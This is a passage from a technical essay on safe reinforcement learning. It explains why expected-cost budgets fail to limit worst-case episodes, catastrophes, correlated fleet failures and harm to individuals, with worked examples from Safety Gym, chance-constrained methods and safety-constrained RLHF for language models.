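Across the nine rows, the average cost of the worst tenth of episodes was between 4.4 and 18.2 times the budget, although the highest figure comes from a single training run. In eight of the rows, the mean cost over all episodes was also above the budget of 25, so those results are weak evidence of what happens when an agent does meet an average budget.

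In the table, only CPO on PointGoal1 has a mean within the budget of 25 and worst episodes far above it. Its mean is 19, but its worst tenth of episodes averaged 139. That mean is taken over three training runs, and the mean of one run may have exceeded the budget.

A later comparison in the same paper includes PointPush1, where the robot has to push a box to a target. OQ-SAC, a method that Tetteh and Fleming assembled themselves, had a mean cost of 20 and a CVaR of 204. Since the mean is about a tenth of the CVaR, nearly all the cost came from the worst tenth of episodes. But at least one of the three runs must have broken the average budget of 25. The standard deviation of CVaR across the runs was 139, and three numbers that average 204 cannot vary that much unless one of them exceeds 250. A run that meets the budget cannot have a CVaR above d/α, which is 250 here.

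SAC-Lagrangian on the same task is a better example, with a mean of 8 and a CVaR of 76, with a standard deviation of only 18. By similar arithmetic, no run can have had a mean above 16 or a CVaR below 49. All three runs therefore stayed well within the average budget, yet their worst tenth of episodes averaged about twice the budget or more. But the agent earned no reward, and neither OQ-SAC on this task nor CPO on PointGoal1 achieved much either. In these navigation tests, the agents that did their task well exceeded both limits.

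### Attempts to bring the tail within budget

A natural response is to target the worst episodes directly in training. Tetteh and Fleming examined 38 training runs (29 on PointGoal1 and 9 on PointButton1) that used four families of stricter constraints.

In one family of methods, a network predicts whether the robot can still avoid a violation, and the policy pursues reward only where the network predicts that it can. Another family tracks the remaining budget, as Sauté RL does. A third keeps the Lagrangian method but adjusts the penalty λ according to the tail of the last ten training episodes instead of their mean. At α = 0.1, that tail is a single episode. The most elaborate family predicts 32 quantiles of each action's future cost and penalizes the policy for the highest ones. This discourages actions with a small chance of a very high cost, even if their average cost is low.

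None of this worked on the navigation tasks. As the constraints became stricter, the reward fell towards zero, but on PointGoal1 CVaR stayed above about 130 and often rose. On PointButton1, where Tetteh and Fleming repeated the test with the last two families, CVaR remained between 200 and 420. They suggest that the hazards may lie where the robot has to go to do its task, which makes it hard to penalise danger without penalising the task. That would explain the loss of reward. The tail may persist simply because costs accrue at every step in a hazard. A robot that no longer pursues its target but comes to rest in a hazard can accumulate a cost of several hundred. Consistent with this, the costliest navigation episodes that Tetteh and Fleming plotted built up their cost over long stretches, not in one burst.

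The results were quite different in locomotion, where a simulated body learns to run and incurs a cost of 1 at each step above a speed limit. OQ-SAC was tail-safe in every training run with the HalfCheetah, Ant and Hopper bodies, and in four of five runs with Walker2d, where the other run had a CVaR of 28.3. On HalfCheetah, OQ-SAC had a reward of 2,868 and zero cost, while SAC-Lagrangian had a reward of 3,255, a mean cost of 308 and a CVaR of 597.

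OQ-SAC penalizes predicted tail cost and explores by trying actions whose reward may be high and whose cost may be low. Neither feature was essential on HalfCheetah and Hopper, where the method remained tail-safe in every run when the penalty used the mean predicted cost instead of the tail, and also when the exploration was switched off. On Hopper, both simplified versions got more reward than the full method. However, all versions used a fine λ that Tetteh and Fleming had fixed separately for each task, so a well-chosen fine may explain much of the success.

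Ordinary methods could also control the tail here with a lower average budget. When Tetteh and Fleming trained SAC-Lagrangian with an average budget of 10 on HalfCheetah and 5 on Hopper, CVaR was under 25 on both. PPO-Lagrangian also kept CVaR under 25 on Hopper with a budget of 5, but none of the budgets they tried on HalfCheetah was low enough. Each result comes from one training run. Only an average budget of 2.5 or lower would have guaranteed this limit on CVaR, so the looser budgets worked because the costs happened not to be concentrated in a few episodes.

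Tetteh and Fleming attribute the difference between the two kinds of task to how often an episode can be both safe and rewarding. A runner can stay just under the speed limit and still cover plenty of ground. In their tests of OQ-SAC, 100% of HalfCheetah episodes and 99.5% of Walker2d episodes were within the budget, with typical rewards near 2,900. On PointGoal2, the episodes within budget earned almost nothing. On PointButton1, some earned a high reward, but only 7% of the total did so.

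This account is plausible, but the experiments do not isolate it from other explanations. Each locomotion task had at least one method that controlled the tail, while no method did so in any navigation task. These two kinds of task differ in many ways besides how often safe, rewarding episodes occur, including what counts as a cost.

Tetteh and Fleming varied only the number of hazards in the navigation task PointGoal1. With one, four and eight hazards, the reward stayed near 27 while CVaR rose from 41 to 82 and then 177. With 16 hazards, the reward fell to 6.8 and CVaR reached 397. No setting was tail-safe, so the comparison does not show at what number of hazards control becomes possible. Each setting also had only one training run.

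The run with two hazards did not fit the pattern. The agent earned no reward and stayed within the budget in 94% of its episodes, but its CVaR was 116. Its ten costliest episodes must have cost 1,162 in total. Four of them cost at most 25 each, so the six over budget averaged at least 177. In the test, this agent satisfies the chance constraint P(C > 25) ≤ 0.1 but fails the CVaR limit by a wide margin.

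The estimates are rough because most come from three training runs, and each run's CVaR is an average of ten episodes. Suppose a policy has a cost of 1,000 in 2% of episodes and zero in the rest. Its true CVaR at α = 0.1 is 0.02 × 1,000 / 0.1 = 200. A test of 100 episodes has a 13% chance (0.98¹⁰⁰) of containing no bad episode, which would make the estimate zero. Such errors could change individual entries in the table, but they are unlikely to explain why no navigation policy passed.

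### SteinGate and BCPPO

Other researchers have tried to control the tail without estimating CVaR during training, because estimates based on a few extreme episodes are noisy. *SteinGate* (Chemingui, Fan and colleagues, 2026) compares the whole distribution of recent costs with a reference distribution that the designer has chosen as acceptable. The algorithm divides each episode's cost by the budget and caps the result at 1. The reference distribution specifies how many episodes should have zero cost, how many may reach the cap, and how the remaining costs should be spread between 0 and 1.

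After each batch of episodes, the algorithm computes a penalty for having too many episodes at the cap or too few at zero. For costs between zero and the cap, it adds a kernelised Stein discrepancy, a statistic that measures how far a sample departs from a given distribution. It uses both to estimate an upper bound on risk. If the bound is below a threshold, the next update optimises reward. Otherwise, the update only reduces cost. The Lagrangian method combines reward and cost in every update.

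Chemingui and colleagues built SteinGate on top of CPO and compared the two with a cost limit of 25. Over the last fifth of training on PointGoal1, 98.7% of SteinGate's episodes stayed within the limit, compared with 25.8% of CPO's. The average reward in compliant episodes was 9.8 with SteinGate and 19.2 with CPO. EVO, which fits a statistical model of extreme values to the tail, complied about as often as SteinGate, but its average reward was only 3.7. Results were similar in CarGoal1. In two tasks where the robot has to follow a circle, SteinGate kept over 99% of episodes within the limit, and its reward was less than a tenth below CPO's.

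These results look better than anything Tetteh and Fleming found in navigation, perhaps partly because the agents trained for ten million steps instead of one million. But the two papers measure different things. SteinGate caps the cost at the budget, so it treats an episode that costs 26 the same as one that costs 900. The share of compliant episodes measures only how often the agent breaks the limit. If the 1.3% of episodes over the limit on PointGoal1 cost 200 each, CVaR at α = 0.1 would be at least 0.013 × 200 / 0.1 = 26, just above the budget, even if every other episode cost nothing. Chemingui and colleagues also claim that SteinGate makes violations less severe, but mean costs and compliance rates are only indirect evidence for that.

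Hou and colleagues instead address the problem that an agent may have too little experience of rare situations to predict their cost. Their method, BCPPO, trains five networks to predict the cost of each action. Each network randomly skips about a fifth of the data, so their predictions tend to diverge where data are scarce. BCPPO then adds a penalty to the action's cost, equal to a constant times the standard deviation of the five predictions. The penalty comes from a formula for pricing options that Louis Bachelier published in 1900, which reduces to this simple form in this setting.

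The disagreement penalty does not constrain the tail. The multiplier λ still responds only to the mean cost and also scales the penalty, so the agent optimizes reward alone whenever λ is zero. In the main experiments, λ was above zero in only 14.2% of updates, and in 0.1% on the Ant task. Hou and colleagues acknowledge this and claim no safety guarantee.

One study trained seven methods on five tasks, with five runs each, for 175 policies in total. It replaced the usual costs with a small cost for forceful actions and a large one whenever the agent's observations, taken together, exceeded a threshold. This produces occasional spikes in cost but does not correspond to any particular physical danger. No other method achieved both a higher average reward and a lower average CVaR than BCPPO on any task. In 17 of the 30 comparisons, however, the other method was better on one of the two measures.

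There is only weak evidence that the disagreement penalty itself reduces tail costs. In shorter training runs, removing the penalty lowered the CVaR of cost per step from 0.41 to 0.36 on one navigation task and raised it from 0.52 to 0.55 on another, against a budget of 0.65. Both changes are small compared with the variation between runs. In a separate test, the networks disagreed more in regions that Hou and colleagues had removed from the training data, but across the agents' ordinary episodes, disagreement had almost no correlation with prediction error.

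In Hou and colleagues' experiment, 18 of the 175 policies met the budget on average but had a CVaR above it, which gives a rough idea of how common this gap is. These results are much milder than Tetteh and Fleming's navigation results, but some of the budgets were generous. On Ant, the budget was 3.4 per step and six of the seven methods had an average CVaR below 0.8, so a CVaR above the budget was unlikely. Each policy was also tested in only 20 episodes, and CVaR was computed over the worst 5%, so each estimate came from a single episode.

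### How readers can misread CVaR

CVaR is an average, so a limit on it does not cap the cost of the worst episode. If 99 test trips have zero cost and one has a cost of 250, CVaR at α = 0.1 is 25, and the policy meets a limit of 25 even though one trip cost ten times that. The limit also allows a cost of 100,000 in one episode out of 40,000, by the inequality derived above. A smaller α makes such episodes rarer but leaves fewer test episodes from which to estimate the tail.

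CVaR notation also differs between papers. Tetteh and Fleming use a subscript of 0.1 for the worst tenth of episodes. Hou and colleagues use α for the confidence level, so their 0.95 refers to the worst twentieth. A reader who mistook 0.95 for the size of the tail would think the figure was an average over nearly all episodes.

Averaging CVaR over several training runs can hide a bad policy, just as averaging cost over episodes can hide a bad episode. In Tetteh and Fleming's locomotion tests, PPO-Lagrangian had an average CVaR of 18 on Hopper and 15 on Ant, both below the limit of 25, but at least one of its three runs on each task exceeded the limit. Tetteh and Fleming therefore counted a method as safe only if every run met the limit.

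A method that trains against CVaR may also control a different quantity from the one a reader expects. The networks in such methods usually predict the discounted cost from the present step onwards, whereas the tests above use the undiscounted cost of complete episodes. OQ-SAC penalises the worst quarter of predicted costs during training, but Tetteh and Fleming judge it by the worst tenth of episodes. Keswani and colleagues adjust their penalty according to the CVaR of recent episodes, but their main results report mean episode cost. That mean is low, but it doesn't show how high the cost is in the worst episodes.

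WCSAC, a 2021 method that appears in several of these comparisons, stands for "Worst-Case Soft Actor Critic", but it constrains CVaR rather than the worst case. Tetteh and Fleming's implementation assumes that future costs follow a normal distribution and estimates CVaR at α = 0.1 as the mean plus about 1.75 standard deviations. The policy in the first section that costs 100 in a tenth of episodes and nothing otherwise has a mean cost of 10 and a standard deviation of 30. The formula would give a CVaR of about 63 for this policy, while the true value is 100.

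In the locomotion tests, this version of WCSAC was tail-safe in every run on HalfCheetah and Ant, although its reward on Ant was negative. On Hopper, the worst tenth of its episodes had an average cost of 180, about seven times the budget.

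## What the budget says about the chance of a catastrophe

A budget on expected cost only loosely limits how often very costly episodes occur. Whether it limits the probability of a catastrophe depends on the cost the designer assigns to one. In common benchmark tasks, every unsafe step has a cost of 1, however serious it is.

### Markov's inequality

Suppose that costs cannot be negative, and choose a cost level k above zero. Episodes that cost k or more contribute at least k × P(C ≥ k) to the expected cost, and all other episodes contribute at least zero. The expected cost is therefore at least k × P(C ≥ k). If it is also at most d, then

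P(C ≥ k) ≤ d / k.

Markov's inequality implies that with d = 25, at most 25% of episodes can cost 100 or more. The bound is very weak for costs just above the budget. If costs are whole numbers, an episode that exceeds a budget of 25 costs at least 26, so the inequality only limits the probability of exceeding the budget to 25/26, or about 96%.

The average alone cannot give a better bound. A policy that costs 26 in 25 out of 26 episodes, and nothing in the other, has a mean of exactly 25. The courier robot from the earlier sections also reaches the bound. Its best policy under the average budget takes the fast route, at a cost of 100, on exactly a quarter of trips. So the worst case that Markov's inequality allows can be the very policy that maximises reward. (A CVaR limit gives the sharper bound derived in the previous section.)

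The derivation fails if costs can be negative. Suppose that half of all episodes cost 100 and the other half cost −50, perhaps because the designer gives credit for repairing damage. The mean is 25, so the inequality would allow at most a quarter of episodes to cost 100, but half of them do. If no episode can cost less than −m, adding m to every cost gives a valid bound, P(C ≥ k) ≤ (d + m) / (k + m). In this example, the bound is 75/150, or one half. If there is no lowest cost, the mean gives no bound on this probability.

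### What one unit of cost stands for

Markov's inequality limits the probability of a high cost, which may differ from the probability of serious harm. *Implicit Safe Set Algorithm for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes one set of Safety Gym tasks in which each step in contact with a pillar costs 1, whether the robot brushes against it or hits it at full speed. In the locomotion tasks of *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023), a step far above the speed limit costs no more than a step just above it. *SafeDreamer* (2023), which trains agents on tasks from this family, merges all safety requirements into a single constraint, so risky areas of floor, fragile vases and moving objects called gremlins all count toward the same budget.

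This is harmless in a simulator, but suppose a real delivery robot incurs a cost of 1 for scraping a wall and also 1 for killing someone. A trip with 25 scrapes then has the same cost as a trip with 24 scrapes and a death. A budget of 25 does not limit the probability of a death, because Markov's inequality with k = 1 gives an upper bound of 25, and every probability is at most 1.

The same problem arises within an episode when the harm depends on the timing of the costs. Suppose a robot arm incurs a cost of 1 for each step in which it presses on a patient's skin. In one episode it presses for 25 separate steps with pauses between them, and in another it presses for 25 consecutive steps. Both episodes cost 25, but only the second might injure the patient. They differ in their longest run of consecutive cost steps, which is 1 in the first episode and 25 in the second. A designer concerned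 about sustained contact could report the average longest run per episode alongside the average cost. That average could still be low if a few episodes had very long runs and most had short ones.

An obvious remedy is to give worse events a higher cost. Belzner and Wirsing (2021), in *Synthesizing Safe Policies under Probabilistic Constraints with Reinforcement Learning*, mention that the cost of a violation could depend on its severity. If a scrape costs 1 and a death costs 10,000, a budget of 25 limits the probability of a fatal trip to 25/10,000, or one in 400. Lowering that limit to one in a million with the same budget would require a death to cost 25 million.

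Severity weights also set an exchange rate between harms. Suppose the robot makes 25 scrapes per trip, and engineers then fit bumpers that prevent ten of them. If a scrape has a weight of 1 and a death has a weight of 10,000, the ten units saved allow one additional death per 1,000 trips. An agent that maximises reward will make this exchange if the riskier behaviour earns more reward than any other use of the ten units. A higher weight for death makes the exchange rarer but doesn't rule it out. An exchange rate is sensible for similar harms, such as scratched paint and a broken lamp, and repair bills provide one. But many people would reject any rate at which preventing scrapes permits a higher risk of death.

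### Limiting the probability directly

A *chance constraint* limits the probability that the cost of an episode exceeds a stated level:

P(C > k) ≤ δ,

where the designer chooses both the level k and the permitted probability δ. With k = 25 and δ = 0.1, this is the VaR limit from the previous section, which lets the courier robot take the fast route on one trip in ten, for an expected reward of 1.9.

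Strictly speaking, neither the chance constraint nor the average budget implies the other, although *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (Lu and Yi, 2026) describes the chance constraint as the stronger requirement. Suppose that the robot also has the middle route, which earns 3 and always costs 25. That cost does not exceed the limit of 25, so the robot can satisfy the chance constraint by taking the middle route on 90% of trips and the fast route on the other 10%. This policy earns 3.7, but its expected cost is 32.5, which breaks the average budget. Because a chance constraint does not depend on how far a cost exceeds k, a designer who wants to limit catastrophes has to set k just below the cost of a catastrophe, which is usually much higher than the everyday budget.

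Chance constraints are harder to work with than average budgets. An algorithm can compute an episode's expected cost one step at a time, by adding up the expected costs of the steps, but whether the total exceeds k depends on the whole history. Lu and Yi deal with this by tracking the remaining allowance, much as Sauté RL does. Their algorithm builds a table of the probability that the agent will overspend, for each combination of situation, remaining allowance and time. It works backwards from the end of the episode, where the probability is 1 if the agent has overspent and 0 if it has not. If an action leads with probability 0.9 to an entry of 0.02 and with probability 0.1 to an entry of 0.3, the probability of overspending after that action is 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.048. The algorithm rounds costs up and the initial allowance down, so rounding can only overstate the risk.

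A designer can avoid this work by using Markov's inequality to choose a stricter budget. If the expected cost is at most δk, the probability of exceeding k is at most δk/k = δ, so an ordinary method with budget δk enforces the chance constraint. For the courier robot with its two original routes, that budget is 0.1 × 25 = 2.5. It lowers the reward to 1.225, over a third less than the chance constraint itself permits.

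In a more realistic test, the loss of reward was much smaller. Lu and Yi simulated a battery in a small electricity network, where the cost measured how badly the transmission lines were overloaded. A chance constraint allowed at most a 15% probability of exceeding the permitted total. The best policy under this constraint earned a reward of 4.464, and the best mixture of policies under the corresponding expected-cost budget earned 4.455, about 0.2% less. The expected-cost budget was stricter and needed more data. With 5,000 samples for each combination of situation and action, Lu and Yi's method chose its best policy in all 60 trials. The expected-cost method returned no policy with up to 10,000 samples, because the data could not rule out that every candidate exceeded the budget.

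### Counting the catastrophe itself

A defender of expected cost can reply that the fault lies with the choice of cost, and that taking an average is harmless. Let an episode cost 1 if a catastrophe occurs in it and 0 otherwise, and let p be the probability of a catastrophe. The expected cost is then

1 × p + 0 × (1 − p) = p.

A budget of 0.0001 on this cost is exactly equivalent to a limit of one in 10,000 on the probability of a catastrophe. *Last-Iterate Global Convergence of Policy Gradients for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses this equivalence to treat chance constraints and expected costs in one framework.

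Geibel and Wysotzki (2011), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, define the risk of a policy as the probability of entering an undesirable or dangerous "error state". They show that this probability can be written as a second sum alongside the reward, which makes the problem a constrained decision process in which the user sets the acceptable risk. They applied their method to a tank that receives liquid at an unpredictable rate and feeds a distillation column. Ray and colleagues likewise claim that well-designed cost functions can express a vast range of constraints.

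This reply is correct, so a critic cannot object to every expected-cost budget on the ground that it leaves catastrophes unlimited. But it does not defend the budgets of 25 in the previous sections, which limit minor and major events by a single total. The reply works only if catastrophes have their own cost function and budget. The standard model already permits this, since Ray and colleagues define it with any number of cost functions, each with its own threshold. In Lu and Yi's version, each constraint has its own cost, level and permitted probability. The delivery robot could then have a budget of 25 for scrapes and a separate one of 0.000001 for deaths, and avoiding scrapes would no longer allow any additional risk of death.

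Different kinds of catastrophe also need separate budgets, unless the designer considers them equally bad. If a battery fire that destroys the building and a fall that kills one person share an indicator, the agent can avoid falls and accept more fires. But the probabilities permitted by separate budgets add up. If ten kinds of catastrophe each have a limit of one in 10,000, the probability that at least one happens can be up to one in 1,000.

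The cost must also count each affected episode only once. Wachi and colleagues show that the probability of at least one unsafe step is at most the expected *number* of unsafe steps. This is Markov's inequality with k = 1, so a budget below 1 on the number of unsafe steps limits the probability of a catastrophe, but the limit may be far stricter than intended. If a robot that catches fire burns for 50 steps, each fire adds 50 to the cost, and a budget of 0.01 allows a fire in only one episode out of 5,000. To count the fire once, the designer can end the episode when the fire starts, or let the cost depend on whether it has already started.

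For training, however, counting every unsafe step has an advantage. Belzner and Wirsing require that a stated share of episodes have zero cost, and that the algorithm reach a stated confidence that this holds. An episode has zero cost exactly when it contains no violations, so the requirement limits the probability of any violation in an episode. But during training their agent still receives the sum of its violations, because the sum gives it more information than a yes or no for the whole episode.

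Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) ran into the same difficulty in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* when they trained a humanoid robot and a small drone. They wanted to limit the probability that the robot left its safe region at any time during an episode, but using the indicator of that event as the cost tended to stall learning, possibly because the indicator is rarely informative. They replaced it with a cost for every step. In the simplest form, an unsafe step costs 1 − δ/N and a safe step costs −δ/N, where N is the number of steps in the episode and δ is the permitted probability. The total is the number of unsafe steps minus δ. If its expected value is at most zero, the expected number of unsafe steps is at most δ, and so is the probability of having any. Some of these costs are negative, but the shifted form of Markov's inequality applies because the total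 cannot fall below −δ.

Discounting weakens this guarantee, and Mestres and colleagues trained with discounting because it worked better. By their formula, a discount factor of 0.999 over 1,000 steps raises the guaranteed limit from δ to about 1.7δ. With a factor of 0.99, a collision near the end of the episode has almost no weight, and the limit rises to about 2,300δ. For any δ above one in 2,300, that limit exceeds 1 and so rules nothing out. The designer can compensate with a stricter constraint, but this sacrifices some performance. Besides the reward, Mestres and colleagues report the share of episodes with at least one violation, which is the relevant measure here and can't be determined from an average cost.

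Rare catastrophes are also hard to learn from. *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning* (2014) argues that an agent must visit error states repeatedly to learn their probability by trial and error. Its examples of such states include helicopter crashes and company bankruptcies. Crashes in a simulator are harmless, but the agent can learn the real risk from them only if the simulator models whatever causes real crashes.

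Even then, catastrophes are too rare to give a strong training signal. Suppose the Lagrangian method trains with a budget of 0.0001 and batches of 100 episodes, and the policy has exactly the permitted risk. About 99 batches in 100 contain no catastrophe, and after each of these the fine λ falls slightly. When a catastrophe occurs, the batch average is 0.01, a hundred times the budget, and λ jumps. The adjustments are correct on average, but most of them are based on batches without a catastrophe. Checking the finished policy is no easier, because confirming so small a probability takes a very large number of episodes.

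### Small probabilities over many trips

A limit on the probability of a catastrophe per episode does not limit the probability over a robot's working life. If each trip has a 1% chance of a catastrophe and trips are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe in 100 trips is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. If the chance is one in a million per trip, the probability reaches about 63% after a million trips. A hypothetical fleet of 1,000 robots that each make 50 trips a day would make a million trips in 20 days.

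To keep the probability of any catastrophe in a year below 1%, this fleet would need a limit of about one in 1.8 billion per trip. A limit per episode is therefore hard to judge without knowing how many episodes there will be, which depends partly on how long each one lasts. In the experiments of Mestres and colleagues, an episode lasts ten seconds. If a drone had a 1% chance of a collision in each episode, independently of the others, it would have a 97% chance of at least one collision in an hour of flight.

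Some papers set the limit for each step instead of each episode. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* lists both a limit on the probability that the total cost is too high and a limit on the probability that the cost of a single step is too high. A per-step limit is much looser than a per-episode limit with the same probability. If each of an episode's 1,000 steps has an independent 0.1% chance of a catastrophe, the policy meets a limit of 0.1% per step, but 63% of its episodes end in catastrophe.

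These figures depend on trips failing independently. If each trip has a 1% chance of catastrophe, the expected number of catastrophes in 100 trips is 1, whether or not the trips are independent. But the probability of at least one can be as low as 1%, if either all 100 trips fail or none does, and as high as 100%, if exactly one trip in every 100 fails.

### Failures that happen together

Suppose a city licenses 1,000 delivery robots, and each robot has a 0.001 probability of injuring one person on any given day. In one case, the injuries have independent causes, such as worn wheels. In the other, all the robots run the same faulty software, and on average one day in a thousand, an unusual condition triggers the fault in every robot.

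| | Independent faults | Shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| Expected injuries per day | 1 | 1 |
| Probability of at least one injury on a given day | 63% | 0.1% |
| Probability of at least ten injuries on a given day | about 1 in 9 million | 0.1% |
| Average injuries on the worst thousandth of days | 5.7 | 1,000 |

The expected cost is the same in both versions, per robot and for the whole fleet. A chance constraint or a CVaR limit on each robot cannot distinguish them either, because each robot has the same distribution of injuries in both. The difference appears only if an "episode" is a day of operation for the whole fleet and the designer constrains something other than the mean. The shared fault then does better under a limit on the probability of *any* injury, because it causes none on 999 days out of 1,000, but worse under a limit on the probability of ten or more.

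A public body has a serious case for treating the two fleets as equal. Over 10,000 days, each injures about 10,000 people, and a person injured alone is no less hurt than a person injured along with a thousand others. Suppose the city could replace the fleet with the shared fault by one with independent faults that injures 1.2 people a day. It would avoid the risk of a thousand injuries in one day, but an average of 73 more people would be injured each year. Those people could fairly ask why their injuries should count for less because they are spread out.

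On the other hand, a thousand injuries in one day may do more harm than a thousand injuries over three years. Hospitals would have to turn people away, and some people would die of injuries they would normally survive. Expected cost can account for these deaths if the cost includes them, but the budget can then no longer be set per trip, because the cost depends on what happens to all robots on the same day and must grow faster than the number of injuries. If the cost were the square of the number of injuries, for example, the expected cost per day would be about 2 for the independent faults and 1,000 for the shared one.

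The city would also discover a mistake in the estimate of 0.001 sooner if the faults were independent. About seven people would be injured in the first week, so the city would soon learn the rate and could withdraw the robots if it was too high. With the shared fault, there is a 69% chance that the first year passes without an injury. From that record, the city could not easily tell whether the true probability was 0.001, 0.0001 or 0.002. One advantage of a shared fault is that a single repair removes it from every robot, whereas wheels keep wearing out.

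Treating the fleets as equal seems reasonable if the city knows both probabilities well and can care for everyone injured. Neither condition is likely to hold for a new, large-scale system, so a public body has good reason to set a stricter limit on the shared fault. It could also reward operators for making such faults less damaging. If the operator split the fleet into ten groups with software that fails independently, each with the same probability of 0.001, bad days would be about ten times as frequent but would usually injure 100 people instead of 1,000. The expected number of injuries would still be 1 per day, so this precaution would not help the operator meet a budget on expected cost.

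## What the budget says about harm to one person

A budget on expected cost averages over people as well as over episodes. An agent can meet it even if nearly all the harm falls on one neighbourhood, one group of users or one person.

### How much cost one group can bear

Suppose that every episode belongs to exactly one group. The groups could be the districts a robot delivers to, the languages in which people write prompts, or the positions from which a task starts. If group 1 makes up a share w₁ of episodes, group 2 a share w₂ and so on, then

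E[C] = w₁ E[C | group 1] + w₂ E[C | group 2] + …

where E[C | group 1] is the expected cost of an episode from group 1. If costs cannot be negative, no single term can exceed the whole sum. When the sum is at most d, a group with share w therefore satisfies

E[C | group] ≤ d / w.

With a budget of 0.01 collisions per trip, a group that accounts for 2% of trips can average 0.01 / 0.02 = 0.5 collisions per trip if nobody else has any. Smaller groups have weaker protection, and a group with 0.1% of trips could average ten collisions per trip.

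Training can produce this extreme case when it earns the most reward within the budget. In an invented city, a robot makes 2% of its trips to a hillside district and the rest to the centre. In both places the slow route causes no collisions and the fast route causes an average of 0.5 per trip. The fast route adds 10 to the reward on the hillside, where the slow route is a long detour, but only 1 in the centre. With a budget of 0.01 collisions per trip, the most rewarding policy takes the fast route on every hillside trip and never in the centre, which raises the average reward by 0.02 × 10 = 0.2 per trip. Using the whole budget in the centre would raise it by only 0.02. The hillside residents have all the collisions because protecting them would reduce the reward most. The double-pendulum agents of Sootla and colleagues treated their starting positions similarly.

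A CVaR limit protects groups without anyone having to name them. If a group accounts for a fraction w of episodes, its average cost cannexceed that of the worst fraction w of all episodes. So if CVaR at α = 0.1 is at most d, every group with at least a tenth of the episodes has an average cost of at most d. For a group with 2% of episodes, the bound is 0.1d / 0.02 = 5d, compared with 50d under the average budget. A single person usually accounts for a far smaller share of episodes, so even the CVaR bound is weak for them.

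### Individual risk and repeated exposure

*Average risk* is the risk per episode or per person, averaged over everyone. *Individual risk* is the probability or expected amount of harm to one particular person. Two hypothetical towns, each with 1,000 people, show how much these risks can differ. In each town, robots injure an average of one person a day, and injuries on different days are independent.

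| | Everyone bears equal risk | Ten people bear all the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Average daily risk per resident | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Daily risk of a person exposed to the robots | 0.001 | 0.1 |
| Chance that an exposed person is injured within a year | 31% | almost 100% |
| Expected injuries per exposed person in a year | 0.365 | 36.5 |
| Expected number of people injured at least once in a year | 306 | 10 |

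A person with a 0.001 risk of harm each day has a 0.999³⁶⁵, or 69%, chance of getting through the year unharmed, and so a 31% chance of being harmed at least once. Risk accumulates over one person's repeated exposure just as it does over a fleet's many trips.

Dividing episodes into groups does not show how often each person is exposed. Suppose a robot has a one in 100,000 chance of injuring someone each time it passes them. A visitor who meets one robot a year has an annual risk of one in 100,000. A receptionist who meets 50 a day on 250 working days has an annual risk of about 12%. The risk per encounter is the same for both, so comparing encounters would show no disparity. To keep the receptionist's annual risk below one in 1,000, the designer would need to reduce the risk per encounter to about one in 12.5 million. A budget per episode can support a claim about individual risk only if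 the designer also knows how many episodes the most exposed person will face.

### From every answer to the average answer

Developers of language models, which answer written prompts, have had to choose between a limit for each case and a limit on the average. For these models, an episode is one answered prompt. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a *reward model* learns to predict their preferences, and the language model then learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

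In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) measured helpfulness and harm separately. Their crowdworkers labelled an answer safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, and ranked pairs of answers once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. The researchers used the safety labels and harmlessness rankings to train a *cost model* to give harmful answers positive scores and harmless ones negative scores, with higher scores for greater harm.

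Dai and colleagues first write down the strict goal of maximising expected reward subject to

C ≤ 0 for every prompt and every answer.

They then remark that guaranteeing safety for all potential answers "is not straightforward using RL methods", and they limit the average instead:

E[C] ≤ 0, or a stricter number.

They train against this average with the Lagrangian method, and a later variant, high-confidence RLHF, adds a statistical guarantee about the same average. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) gives a similar reason for the change, calling the strict problem "hard to solve using neural networks". A more basic obstacle is that a language model normally gives every possible text some probability, however tiny, so hardly any model could satisfy the strict limit literally.

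The change matters more in Safe RLHF than in Safety Gym, where a budget of zero still rules out any cost. In Safe RLHF a harmless answer has a negative cost, so it can offset a harmful one. The bound d/w also fails because costs can be negative. If 98% of answers score −10, the other 2% can average +490 without pushing the overall average above zero.

Dai and colleagues say that a stricter limit on the average score controls the probability of harmful answers. Lowering the average may well reduce that probability in practice, but it guarantees little. If the lowest possible score is −20 and the average must be at most −7, then by the shifted form of Markov's inequality from the previous section, up to 13/20, or 65%, of answers could still score zero or more.

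### Safety compensation

Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, call this problem "safety compensation". In their example, a model answers two prompts, with costs of −10 and +5. The average cost is −2.5, so the model meets the limit of zero even though its second answer is unsafe.

They compared their own method, RePO, with Safe RLHF and SACPO on two small language models, Alpaca-7B and Llama3.2-3B. Like Safe RLHF, SACPO aims to keep the average cost under a limit. Safe RLHF's cost model scored the answers to a set of test prompts. GPT-4 also judged answers, but to a partly different set of prompts, so the last two columns are not directly comparable.

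| Language model | Training method | Mean cost | Answers within the limit, by cost model | Safe answers, by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.2-3B | None of the three | 7.51 | 41.59% | 21.98% |
| Llama3.2-3B | Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.74% | 45.91% |
| Llama3.2-3B | SACPO | 4.12 | 53.73% | 24.95% |
| Llama3.2-3B | RePO | −12.43 | 91.46% | 68.60% |
| Alpaca-7B | None of the three | 6.24 | 43.99% | 23.74% |
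| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.58% | 51.16% |
| Alpaca-7B | SACPO | −8.32 | 80.72% | 59.50% |
| Alpaca-7B | RePO | −13.85 | 96.08% | 72.03% |

With Safe RLHF, Llama3.2-3B had a mean cost well inside the limit of zero, yet nearly a quarter of its answers exceeded that limit.

RePO (Rectified Policy Optimization) rectifies each cost C by replacing it with max(C, 0), so negative costs become zero. The costs of −10 and +5 become 0 and 5, and their average is 2.5 instead of −2.5. The average rectified cost is zero only if no answer exceeds the limit.

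In training, the cost model sorts each batch of answers into safe and unsafe. For safe answers, the update only improves helpfulness. For unsafe answers, it weighs helpfulness against cost, using a penalty weight λ. After each batch, λ rises in proportion to the average rectified cost. λ never falls, unlike the multiplier in the Lagrangian method.

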